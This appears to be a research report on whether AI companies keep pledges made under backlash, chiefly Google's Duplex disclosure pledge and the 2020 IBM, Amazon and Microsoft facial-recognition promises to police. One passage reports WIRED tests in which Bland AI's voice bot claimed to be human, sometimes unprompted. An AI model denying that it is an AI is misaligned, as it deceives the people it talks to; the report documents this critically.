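# Do AI company pledges made under public backlash survive later business pressure?

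## What is a pledge made under backlash, and how can one tell whether it was kept?

In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles to remove a 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In June 2020, Microsoft refused to sell facial recognition to American police departments (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020), and it has not announced a reversal.

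Both companies were answering critics. Google drew up its principles after an outcry over its work for the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), an article by the privacy-advocacy group EPIC. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke a day after Amazon had paused similar sales for a year, and said it was a moment for the company to listen and do more. AI companies have made many such promises, and this report asks what happens to them once the criticism fades and a customer offers money for what was ruled out.

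A pledge is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, at a time when no law requires it. A backlash pledge is one that the company announces in response to criticism from the public, its employees or politicians, within weeks or months of that criticism. Whether the company was responding to the criticism is a question of motive, which outsiders have to infer from the timing and from what executives say when they announce the pledge.

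Usually, nobody has the power to punish a company for breaking a pledge or the right to sue over it. A law, by contrast, binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A contract gives a named counterparty the right to sue. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine the commitments on testing, security and transparency that 15 AI companies gave the US government in 2023 (Apple became the 16th a year later). They point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty, so a company can sign and then do nothing, or do something that nobody outside can check.

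Those White House commitments fall just outside the category, because the companies made them amid general unease about AI in 2023, not in response to a particular scandal. Much the same is true of safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. Both are useful for comparison with backlash pledges. A law can also later require what a company pledged voluntarily. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article drawing on the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' safety policies, notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. When applying the definition, only the law in force on the day of the promise counts.

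A usage policy sets rules for what customers may do with a company's AI, so it binds the customers rather than the company. Microsoft's police promise now has a counterpart in its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Customers must follow the current version, which Microsoft may update from time to time, and Microsoft alone decides whether a violator loses access. When a promise moves from a speech into a usage policy, it becomes more detailed and can be enforced against customers, but the company can also edit it at any time.

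### Why companies pledge, and why the reason can fade

Boycotts seem to take few customers away from a company. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, the management scholar Brayden King describes purchasing data in which people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who had not supported it. King thinks companies listen because of the media attention and the threat to their reputation.

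McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, used press releases to study how companies responded to boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. They counted the good works each target publicised in the six months after the boycott was announced. They argue that companies under threat use such publicity to dilute the bad image without having to rebut the charge, and that the good works need not relate to what the boycotters wanted. This is a reason to be a little wary of backlash pledges, since an announcement can improve a company's image the day it appears, before the company has changed anything.

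Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, wrote the company's decision down as an inequality. A campaign consists of a demand x_D, a reward r if the company gives in (praise, say, or a promise to leave it alone) and a harm h if it refuses. Let π(x₀) stand for the company's profit under its current practice and π(x_D) for its lower profit after conceding. The company concedes only if

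π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

The harm can come from customers, students whom activists discourage from working at the company, politicians who take an interest, and investors who want a higher return. Regulators can also give the company a motive. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models companies, activists and a regulator over time, and finds that when a regulator is present, the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules.

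In an invented example, a company earns 100 from its present business and would earn 95 without police customers. Praise for pledging to drop them is worth 1, and a campaign against the company if it refuses would cost it 8. Pledging leaves it with 96 and refusing with 92, so it pledges. Baron and Diermeier model only a single encounter, but one can repeat the calculation for two years later. The company has already received the praise by then, and breaking the pledge would bring brief bad press costing perhaps 2, so keeping it yields 95 and breaking it 98. If a police contract worth another 20 becomes available, breaking the pledge yields 118, and even the original campaign at full strength would no longer be enough to deter the company.

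In the model, the activist does best by raising the demand until the company is only just willing to concede. If real campaigns work that way, a company starts with barely enough reason to keep its pledge, and a small drop in public anger is enough to make it break the pledge. Real companies mostly write their own pledges, though, and can choose ones that require little, which are more likely to be kept but less useful to everyone else.

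Public attention to a problem tends to drop. In 1972 Anthony Downs described a cycle in which alarm gives way to a realisation of what progress would cost, and then to declining interest. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, and found a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. But in the five areas where they could compare the years before and after the peak, activity averaged 66 percent higher afterwards. Governments set up agencies when concern peaks, and the agencies' staff and budgets can outlast that concern, whereas a company can publish a pledge without setting up anything to carry it out.

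Corporate climate targets offer more direct evidence on rewards and penalties. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after firms announced the targets, which is the reward r in the inequality. When 88 of the firms missed their targets, the researchers found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment, ratings or shareholder proposals, so those firms faced almost no penalty h.

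Meanwhile, the cost of complying can rise, most obviously when the pledge conflicts with a large contract, but also when a rival never made the same promise. Baron and Diermeier show that a company that concedes earns less than otherwise identical competitors, so it has a reason to want them to concede too. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network's campaign over bank lending, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to make similar changes.

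Gallagher describes the same pressure among AI developers, where a company that pauses falls behind those that continue. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but his remark suggests that business pressure may change how a company interprets a promise well before anyone changes the wording.

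A new government can also change the business case for keeping a pledge, by changing what officials want to buy and what they will object to. Google revised its principles weeks after its chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, though the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

### Five facts and five verdicts

Judging whether a company kept a pledge starts with the pledge's exact wording. Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights", which specifies the product, the type of buyer, the country and the condition for ending the pledge. A pause in selling or using a technology, with or without an end date, is called a moratorium. The criticism that prompted the pledge is the best guide to what the public thought the company was promising. The business pressure that followed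 also matters, because keeping a pledge shows little if nobody has offered the company money to break it.

A pledge held until the date the company first departed from it, which may be well before any change to the text. It also matters whether the company announced the change. A silent revision is a material change that the company's own account of the revision does not identify. When the news agency AFP asked Google about the missing promises in 2025, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention them, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

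Suppose, then, that after a wave of protests a company announces: "We will not sell X to police." Five verdicts cover what may follow.

| Verdict | Meaning | Conduct that would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company's conduct matches the ordinary meaning of the pledge | Police want X, offer to pay for it, and do not get it from the company by any route |
| Kept by narrow reading | The company says it complies, but only on a tighter interpretation than the public was likely to take | Police get X through a dealer, and the company says it sold them nothing |
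| Weakened | The pledge still exists but covers less, binds less or has more exceptions | The text now reads "We will not sell X to police for live surveillance" |
| Reversed | The company withdraws the pledge or does what it said it would not do | The sentence disappears from the website, or a police department signs a contract for X |
| Untested | No serious business reason to break the pledge has arisen, or too little time has passed | No police department has asked for X |

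Each promise in a document is judged separately. Google's 2025 revision also loosened a promise about human rights but did not remove it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) contrasts the old refusal to build technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights principles with the new offer of due diligence to "align with" them. A change like that counts as a weakening, even if a neighbouring sentence was deleted.

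Gallagher sorts the failures of AI safety commitments into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them, categories that overlap considerably with those in the table. A company that evades its rules usually reads them narrowly. One that ignores them has reversed them in practice while leaving the text unchanged, and one that changes them has weakened or reversed them, depending on what remains.

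Without an "untested" category, promises that required nothing of the company would be counted as kept. For example, 14 of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues assessed scored full marks on labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because the company made no audio or image models. Similarly, Smith said in 2020 that Microsoft was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department at the time.

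The invented pledge is seven words long, and a company could depart from it in at least four ways without breaking any of them:

- It could sell X to a reseller, which then sells it to police.
- It could sell X to a federal agency, and say that "police" meant city and county departments.
- It could sell X abroad, on the ground that the protests were about police at home.
- It could put the same capability into a product with another name, and say that the pledge covered only X.

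The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* reports that, within about a week of its pledge, Microsoft had refused to say whether it would sell to federal agencies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration, which it had courted with demonstrations and a training session. Microsoft's current code for customers closes some ways around a pledge but leaves others open. It bars facial recognition "by or for" a state or local police department in the United States. The word "for" should cover a contractor working on a department's behalf, but the ban does not name federal agencies. Biometric Update reported that Microsoft had also written limits on law enforcement into the rules for a newer product line, Azure OpenAI Service.

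The test is what an ordinary reader would have understood the pledge to mean in the week it was made. That reader would count federal agents as police, and would not care which company sold the product or whose brand it carried. Sales abroad are harder to judge. The pledge's wording covers every police force in the world, but the protests concerned one country's police, so a company could in good faith have read it as covering only that country. "Kept by narrow reading" therefore means that the company and its audience understood the promise differently, and the company acted on its own understanding. It does not imply that the company lied.

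### What outsiders can see

The cases available for study are a biased sample of corporate promises. In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) found in boycott data that companies with a reputable, socially responsible image were more likely to become targets, and suggest that activists choose them for the publicity. According to a Scholars Strategy Network brief, the most visible companies may not be the ones committing the worst abuses. The record therefore overrepresents well-known companies relative to small vendors that journalists don't follow. Lists of broken promises add to the bias. ControlAI describes its *Artificial Guarantees* as a collection of inconsistent statements and broken promises. It is useful for finding cases, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it omits kept promises.

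Companies that keep their pledges get little press coverage. Jiang and colleagues found that 633 firms had met their emissions targets, but only 48 of them got any press for it. Journalists covered just three of the 88 misses, all of which the firms had admitted in their own sustainability reports, and none of the 320 targets whose outcome the firms never disclosed. Coverage of emissions targets thus depended on what companies chose to disclose. AI pledges made under backlash may well be different, because reporters remember a promise that began in the headlines, and a broken one makes a better story. This is a guess about newsrooms, but if it is right, the famous cases overstate how often such pledges fail.

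Outsiders can also see a company's documents much more easily than its conduct. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company only on what it had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. A zero meant that they had found no adequate public evidence, so a company could still be doing the work in private. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model), where some secrecy is reasonable.

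The opposite error is also possible. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The judgements are hard even when scorers have all the evidence. Two scorers working separately agreed on 363 of 480, about three in four.

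The AI Safety Index, a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, similarly depends on company documents. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers worked largely from public material, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. The institute is also an advocate that has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

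Anyone who saved the old version of a page can see that a sentence was deleted, but a sale may leave no public trace. A verdict of "kept" therefore often means only that no departure from the pledge has become public. Microsoft's emails to the Drug Enforcement Administration from 2017 and 2018, for example, became public only in June 2020, after the ACLU had sued the agency and the FBI over the secrecy of their face recognition programmes.

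## Did Google's phone bot keep telling people it was a bot?

On 8 May 2018, at its annual developer conference, Google played recordings of a computer program called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex turned the other person's speech into text, used a neural network to work out a reply, and read the reply aloud with a speech synthesiser. It could handle only a few narrow tasks, but it sounded like a person when doing them. In the salon call, excerpted in Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People, but I Can't Wait for It*, Duplex asked for "a woman's haircut for a client", then said "um", and gave the receptionist no sign that she was talking to a machine.

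Google deliberately added the hesitations. Its launch post, *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), explained that an "uh" covers the time the system needs for processing, and that people in user studies found such conversations more natural. The post also called transparency a key part of the service, but it proposed making "the intent of the call" clear, which a caller can do without disclosing that it is a machine.

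The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote on Twitter that the assistant was "pretending to be human not only without disclosing that it's a bot", but with added noises to deceive the person on the line. She called the cheering in the hall horrifying. Google answered on 10 May, two days after the demonstration. It said it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and would make sure that "the system is appropriately identified" (Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*).

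The word "appropriately" left Google a lot of room to interpret its statement. For the BuzzFeed News article *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, Montgomery asked whether the company meant disclosing that an AI was calling, that the AI might be recording, or something else. Google declined to say. Montgomery also asked whether the statement was a response to the backlash, and a spokesperson pointed to its line about valuing "the discussion around Google Duplex". That reply and the timing are enough to call the statement a backlash pledge. Most people who read the news that week would have taken it to mean that the bot would identify itself as a bot to whoever answered the phone.

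### The first calls

Google adopted something close to that reading within seven weeks. When it showed Duplex to reporters in late June 2018, the bot's opening included the words "I'm Google's automated booking service", and the caller ID read "Google Assistant", according to SiliconANGLE's *Despite critiques, Google pushes ahead with public testing of Duplex talking AI* (2018). Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service* describes a demonstration call in which a reporter told the voice it sounded a little weird and asked whether it was a human or a computer. It replied that it was an automated Google voice service. This went a little further than the pledge, because Google had not explicitly promised an honest answer to a direct question.

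A second version of the opening was a less clear disclosure. The voice introduced itself as the Google Assistant and added, "This automated call will be recorded." Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* notes that the part about recording played only in states that require such a notice. If the whole sentence was omitted in other states, receptionists there didn't hear the word "automated" and would have had to know what the Google Assistant was to recognize the caller as a bot.

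By then Google also had a business reason to make it less obvious that the caller was a bot. Scott Huffman, the Assistant's vice president of engineering, said that when the company tried a plainly digital voice, people hung up and bookings failed. Google therefore kept the human-sounding voice, with its "um"s, and relied on the opening sentence to tell people they were talking to a bot.

The first apparent breach came in November 2018, when Google released Duplex to a small group of Pixel phone owners in four American cities. VentureBeat filmed a call to a San Francisco restaurant in which the caller said, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded", but didn't mention automation. BGR's *Google Duplex Phone Calls Aren't Doing A Good Job* and The Verge reported this as a failure to disclose. Google then explained that a human had made the call, because it was using human operators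 for some calls to establish a baseline, and that only the automated calls included the disclosure.

### When the caller is a person

Six months later, Google was still using human callers. For The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019), reporters tried Duplex on more than a dozen restaurants and got four bookings, three of them made by human callers. At one restaurant, a waiter took a call from a man with an Irish accent. Asked whether he was a robot, the caller laughed and said, "No, I'm not a robot." Google later confirmed that he worked in a call centre.

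Google told the newspaper that humans started about 25 percent of Duplex calls and stepped in at some point in about 15 percent of the calls the automated system started. Out of 100 calls, people would therefore start 25 and step in on about 11 of the other 75. *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019), an article on the trade site Voicebot, uses the same calculation to report some human involvement in 36 percent of calls. The newspaper's three out of four is much higher, but four bookings in one small Californian city are weak evidence of the national share.

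The Voicebot article's further claim that Google had never indicated that humans were involved is too harsh. The launch post of May 2018 said that the system would signal to a human operator when it could not complete a task, and BGR's *Surprise* (2019) found a line in Google's help pages warning businesses to expect an automated system or, in some cases, "a manual operator". But Google had not advertised that people, rather than the bot, started a quarter of the calls. Its reasons for using human callers were that it sometimes could not tell whether a restaurant took reservations, or suspected that the user was a spammer.

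None of this breaks the pledge, which was meant to stop people mistaking a machine for a person. In the one fully automated booking in the newspaper's test, the bot began by introducing itself as Google's automated booking service. The restaurant knew about the test in advance, but Google's software presumably had no information about it.

But the human callers make the pledge harder to check. If a restaurant manager hears no announcement, the caller may be a bot breaking the pledge or a person, who has no need to announce anything, and the two can sound alike. Gruber (2018) quotes the account of a reporter who deliberately confused the bot in June 2018 until another voice took over. The reporter had to ask a Google manager afterwards whether that voice was human, and was stunned to learn that it was. Only Google's records can show which kind of caller it was, so in November 2018 outsiders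 had to take the company's word.

When a person takes over a call from the bot, the opening statement that the call is automated also stops being true. This seems fairly harmless. It would be a real breach if a human started a call and passed it to a bot without saying so, but the reports from 2018 and 2019 do not describe this.

People can also miss the announcement. A Verge article, reposted by TechYes, reported that a waitress in Queens, New York, had answered a Duplex call during a lunch rush. She had not seen the caller ID, could not remember whether the caller had mentioned recording, and would never have guessed that she was speaking to an AI. Another restaurant worker thought it odd that the AI had called back in a different, Irish voice, but she may well have been talking to a person, since an Irishman worked in the call centre.

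### From 2019 to 2026

Google's later wording was more explicit than the original pledge. In October 2019, Google announced a pilot in New Zealand in which Duplex would ask shops for their holiday hours, and wrote that "As always, we'll disclose that the business is speaking with an automated system". During the pandemic, Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls* gave sample openings for businesses to listen for, including one with the phrase "I'm an automated service". Human callers had also become rare by late 2020, when 99 percent of Duplex calls were entirely automated, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*.

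Google expanded the service again in 2025, when it began letting people request calls to local businesses to check prices. Introducing the test in January, Google product lead Rose Yao said "we clearly disclose calls", in a statement reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ask For Me*. At the wider launch in July, Google said that each call would begin by announcing an automated system calling on behalf of a user, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*. In November, the company extended the calls to shops selling toys, electronics and beauty products. Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, describes that version as Duplex with a large upgrade from Gemini, Google's general AI model.

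In May 2026 Google announced that it would roll out the calls across the United States that summer for categories such as home repair, beauty and pet care, some of which they had already covered in 2025. In September it let owners of its Pixel 11 phone test calls placed by the Gemini assistant (TechSpot, *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*, 2026). In November its Ask Maps feature began to call businesses too (Southern, *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*, 2026).

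Google's current help page, *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts*, still gives businesses two examples of how a call might open. Both include the words "This is an automated service", which make clear that the caller isn't a person, though neither uses the term "AI". But both examples are for calls in which Google collects facts for its own listings, such as opening hours. A separate Google page on calls made on behalf of customers describes them as automated, monitored and recorded but gives no script.

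Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026) says that the AI identifies itself as an automated system on those calls. This matches Google's statement from the year before and may simply repeat it, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner than for 2018 and 2019, when reporters listened to the calls themselves.

Google still has a reason to drop the announcement. In *Google's AI Is Calling*, Symes (2025) analysed calls tracked by Invoca, which sells call-handling software, and found that businesses left 26 percent of Google's AI pricing calls unanswered. Of the answered calls, 49 percent produced no price. Symes does not compare these figures with calls from human customers, and many plumbers will not quote anyone a price over the phone. But if some staff dismiss a caller because it is a machine, Google would get more answers by sounding like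 an ordinary customer.

### Why has this pledge lasted?

Keeping it costs Google one short sentence per call. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, conceding barely lowers profit, so even mild embarrassment is enough to make a breach unprofitable. Every call also has a witness. In November 2018 reporters noticed a missing word on one of the first calls Duplex made for the public, and Google had to explain itself. A company that quietly sells software to a police force does not have a restaurant manager on the other end of the line. (How far low cost and easy checking protect pledges in general is a question for a later section.)

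California law does not seem to require Duplex to identify itself as a bot. The state passed its bot disclosure law, SB 1001, in September 2018, after Google had shown reporters its announcement, and the law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The statute defines a bot as an automated online account, and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, so an ordinary telephone call seems to fall outside it. Since 2025, a separate California law, AB 2905, has required robocallers to reveal an artificial voice in a prerecorded message, but Duplex holds a live conversation.

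The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law on robocalls. Callers who use them generally need prior consent to call mobile phones and, with more exceptions, homes. The consent rule mostly doesn't cover ordinary business landlines, which Duplex often calls. The commission also requires artificial-voice messages to identify the business responsible, but a bot could comply by naming Google without saying that it is a bot. In August 2024 the commission proposed requiring AI-generated calls to disclose that they are AI-generated, but the proposal has no legal force.

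The EU's AI Act comes closest to turning Google's pledge into law. Under Article 50, which applies from 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. This covers phone calls. But Google offers bookings and price checks by phone only in the United States, so for now the Act can apply at most to Google's calls to European businesses about their own listings.

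Older state laws have had a more visible effect on Duplex. In March 2019 Google left seven states out of its rollout. It told Fortune that it wanted to respect local and state laws, but did not name the laws. Google still excludes five of the seven states (Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska) from calls on behalf of customers.

Other companies have treated disclosure as optional. In June 2024, Lauren Goode and Tom Simonite reported in WIRED on Bland AI, a start-up that sells voice agents to businesses (*This Viral AI Chatbot Will Lie and Say It's Human*). They instructed its public demonstration bot to call as a children's dermatology office and tell an imaginary 14-year-old patient that it was human, and it did. In other tests, the bot denied being an AI without being told to. The reporters' tests involved no real patients, but they show that concealment was technically easy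 and that a company could offer a product capable of it. Bland's customers may want a bot that passes for one of their own staff, whereas Google puts its own name on the call and takes the blame if someone feels deceived.

The verdict is that Google kept its pledge. No automated Duplex call is publicly known to have hidden that it was automated, so there is no date of first departure or announced retreat to record. Confidence is high for 2018 and 2019, because reporters heard the bot identify itself and Google explained the call that lacked such a disclosure. Confidence is moderate for 2025 and 2026, when Google was making far more kinds of calls and most of the evidence came from Google.

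## What became of the 2020 promises to keep facial recognition from police?

Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to restrict facial recognition. Unlike people who answer Duplex's calls, who can hear whether the bot introduces itself, a person whose face police search for in a database usually never learns of it, and neither does anyone else outside the police and their supplier. Most of what outsiders know about the results of the promises comes from contract notices, a government inventory and the companies' terms of service.

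### How a computer matches faces

A facial recognition system converts a photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and scores how similar two templates are. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system treats the two faces as a match. Microsoft's documentation for its own service distinguishes between one-to-one and one-to-many matching. One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored template, as when a banking app checks a customer's selfie against the photo on an identity card. One-to-many matching compares a face with every template in a database and returns a list of candidates. Police who have a picture of a suspect but no name need one-to-many matching.

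A one-to-many search also gives the system many more chances to be wrong. If it mistakes one stranger for another with probability f, a search of N faces will produce about N × f wrong matches. If f is one in a million, a banking app would accept about one in a million impostors. But the UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, so a single search would turn up about 16 strangers. Requiring a closer match would remove some of them, but the system would then miss more of the people it should find.

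Amazon had defended its facial recognition system, Rekognition, against critics for two years before the promises. FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reports that in 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with mugshots and got 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon argued that false positives showed the need for a suitable confidence threshold, not a flaw in the technology. In 2019, after Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that Rekognition misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, a group of researchers called on Amazon to stop selling it to law enforcement.

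### Three promises in four days

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against racism in policing spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress about police reform, naming Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and announced that IBM had withdrawn its facial recognition products. Amazon announced its own pledge in a two-paragraph blog post on 10 June, and Brad Smith announced Microsoft's at a Washington Post event on 11 June.

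| Company | Wording | Whom it covered | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | All customers | No end stated |
| Amazon | "We're implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" | Police, with no country named | After one year |
| Microsoft | "will not sell facial-recognition technology to police departments in the United States" | US police departments | When a national law "grounded in human rights" governs the technology |

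IBM's wording comes from the full letter reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* (Bernoff). Amazon's comes from *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* (Amazon), and Microsoft's comes from *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020).

All three count as backlash pledges. Krishna and Smith themselves connected their announcements to the protests. Amazon's post mentioned only Congress, so the evidence for a link is the timing and earlier pressure. Access Now, a digital rights group, said the move came after years of demands from civil society and investors, and shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition on 27 May, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

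The promises differed more than the headlines suggested. Amazon paused police use, which should include departments that already had an account, while Microsoft ruled out only sales. IBM's sentence about its products did not mention police. Krishna added that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights.

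IBM would continue supporting clients who already used its facial recognition products, Axios reported at the time, according to ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. But journalists read IBM's letter as a complete exit. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020) reproduced the headline "IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology".

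### IBM and the Home Office

Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, reported that IBM signed a £54.7 million contract in the summer of 2023, three years after its pledge, to develop the Biometrics Matcher Platform for the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration. According to WRAL TechWire, IBM would spend five years taking over a system that Fujitsu had built, retiring its old algorithms and creating new ways to search it.

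IBM was to start with fingerprints and later add face matching for immigration, which the Home Office described in the contract notice as "an enabler for strategic facial matching for law enforcement". In the final stage, IBM would deliver face matching for law enforcement. Officials could compare a person's photo with the images in a database, which is called one-to-many matching. In September 2020, three months after Krishna's letter, IBM had called this the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other human rights violations.

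IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, said the company still did not offer general purpose facial recognition, and that the platform helped police and immigration services identify suspects from fingerprints and photos. The platform could not accept video, which a system would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, replied that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should stop selling it. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to get the contract.

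If Mahmoudi is right, many governments are in the wrong along with IBM. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* points out that border and law enforcement agencies in dozens of countries use one-to-many matching. Whether IBM did what it had led people to expect is a narrower question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether those agencies are wrong.

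IBM's defence depends mainly on the words "general purpose". Biometric Update found that IBM had used the phrase in a 2020 policy paper without specifically defining it. Presumably IBM means a product that any customer can buy and use for anything, so a system it builds for one ministry would fall outside the promise. But much of the letter was about the police, and few people who read it in June 2020 would have guessed that IBM was leaving itself free to build them a face-matching system.

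The face-matching algorithm that the Home Office uses, and had chosen for a planned national police service, comes from the French company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. If that algorithm runs on IBM's platform, IBM could also argue that it supplies no "IBM facial recognition", though its spokesman did not make that argument. It would be a weak excuse, because Krishna's letter also opposed the misuse of other vendors' technology.

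It is unclear how much police face matching IBM's platform has delivered. Biometric Update's *UK publishes tender for police facial recognition* reported that the Home Office issued a separate tender in July 2024 for facial matching software for law enforcement, so another supplier may be doing some of the work in the final stage.

IBM apparently removed Krishna's letter from its website in early 2022, more than a year before the contract, according to archived copies TechSpot checked. Companies delete old posts for many reasons, and the gap makes it unlikely that IBM removed the letter to prepare for this deal. But anyone checking the wording now has to rely on copies kept by others.

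IBM kept its promise about general purpose products only under a narrow reading. It first departed from the promise's ordinary meaning in the summer of 2023, when it signed the contract, and it did not announce a change because it maintains that there wasn't one. A critic could fairly call this a reversal, but "narrow reading" is the better description because IBM claims to comply and its wording leaves some room for the claim. IBM has a stronger case that it kept its promise not to condone mass surveillance. Most people would not use that term for searching a database for one suspect, and IBM warned in 2020 about what one-to-many systems could be used for, without claiming that every search is surveillance.

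### Amazon and the FBI

Amazon narrowed its pledge about two weeks after announcing it. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* draws on archived copies of the terms that customers must accept. On 24 June 2020, the terms did not mention the moratorium. By 26 June they included it, but only for police use in criminal investigations, a limit absent from the 10 June blog post.

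Amazon has since described the narrower version as if it were the original, without acknowledging the change. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon told shareholders that the moratorium it had imposed in June 2020 applied to police departments' use of face comparison in connection with criminal investigations, and a spokesperson repeated this almost word for word in 2024. Nobody reading the blog post would have known about this limit. Amazon could reply that the post was a summary and the terms supplied the detail, and most police face searches presumably do serve a criminal investigation.

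In another respect Amazon did more than it had promised. Its one-year moratorium was due to end in June 2021, and Congress had passed no law on facial recognition, so Amazon could have resumed sales then without breaking its word. But in May 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely, without explaining why.

It is unclear whether the pledge covers the FBI. In January 2024 FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had added an FBI project called Project Tyr to its public inventory of AI uses. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of using Rekognition on lawfully acquired images and videos, and was customising it to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". "Identifying information" could mean faces, but it could also mean tattoos or number plates.

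Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would tell FedScoop whether the project gave the FBI access to face matching. Amazon said that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false", and that nothing in the entry indicated a violation. It also pointed out that Rekognition does many things besides analysing faces. Customers need separate permissions for different functions, so the FBI could search for guns without being able to search for people. When Computer Weekly asked the FBI which functions it could use, the FBI declined to comment. Computer Weekly also asked Amazon whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, and whether local police could reach the face-matching functions through the FBI. Amazon's spokesperson largely repeated the company's earlier statement and answered neither question.

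FedScoop cites a 2019 NextGov report that the FBI began testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage in 2018. The Justice Department did not respond when FedScoop asked whether Project Tyr was the same project. But nobody has shown that the FBI used Rekognition to match faces after June 2020.

The current wording doesn't settle the matter either. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, as updated on 11 May 2026, still contain the moratorium on face comparison "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", with an exception for finding missing persons. They give no end date and do not limit the moratorium to the United States. Just above it, however, is a set of rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison for criminal investigations. Such an agency must:

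- have a trained person examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match that could affect someone's civil liberties;
- train the staff who rely on the results;
- obtain an independent review, such as a warrant, before using Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm;
- tell the public how it uses facial recognition.

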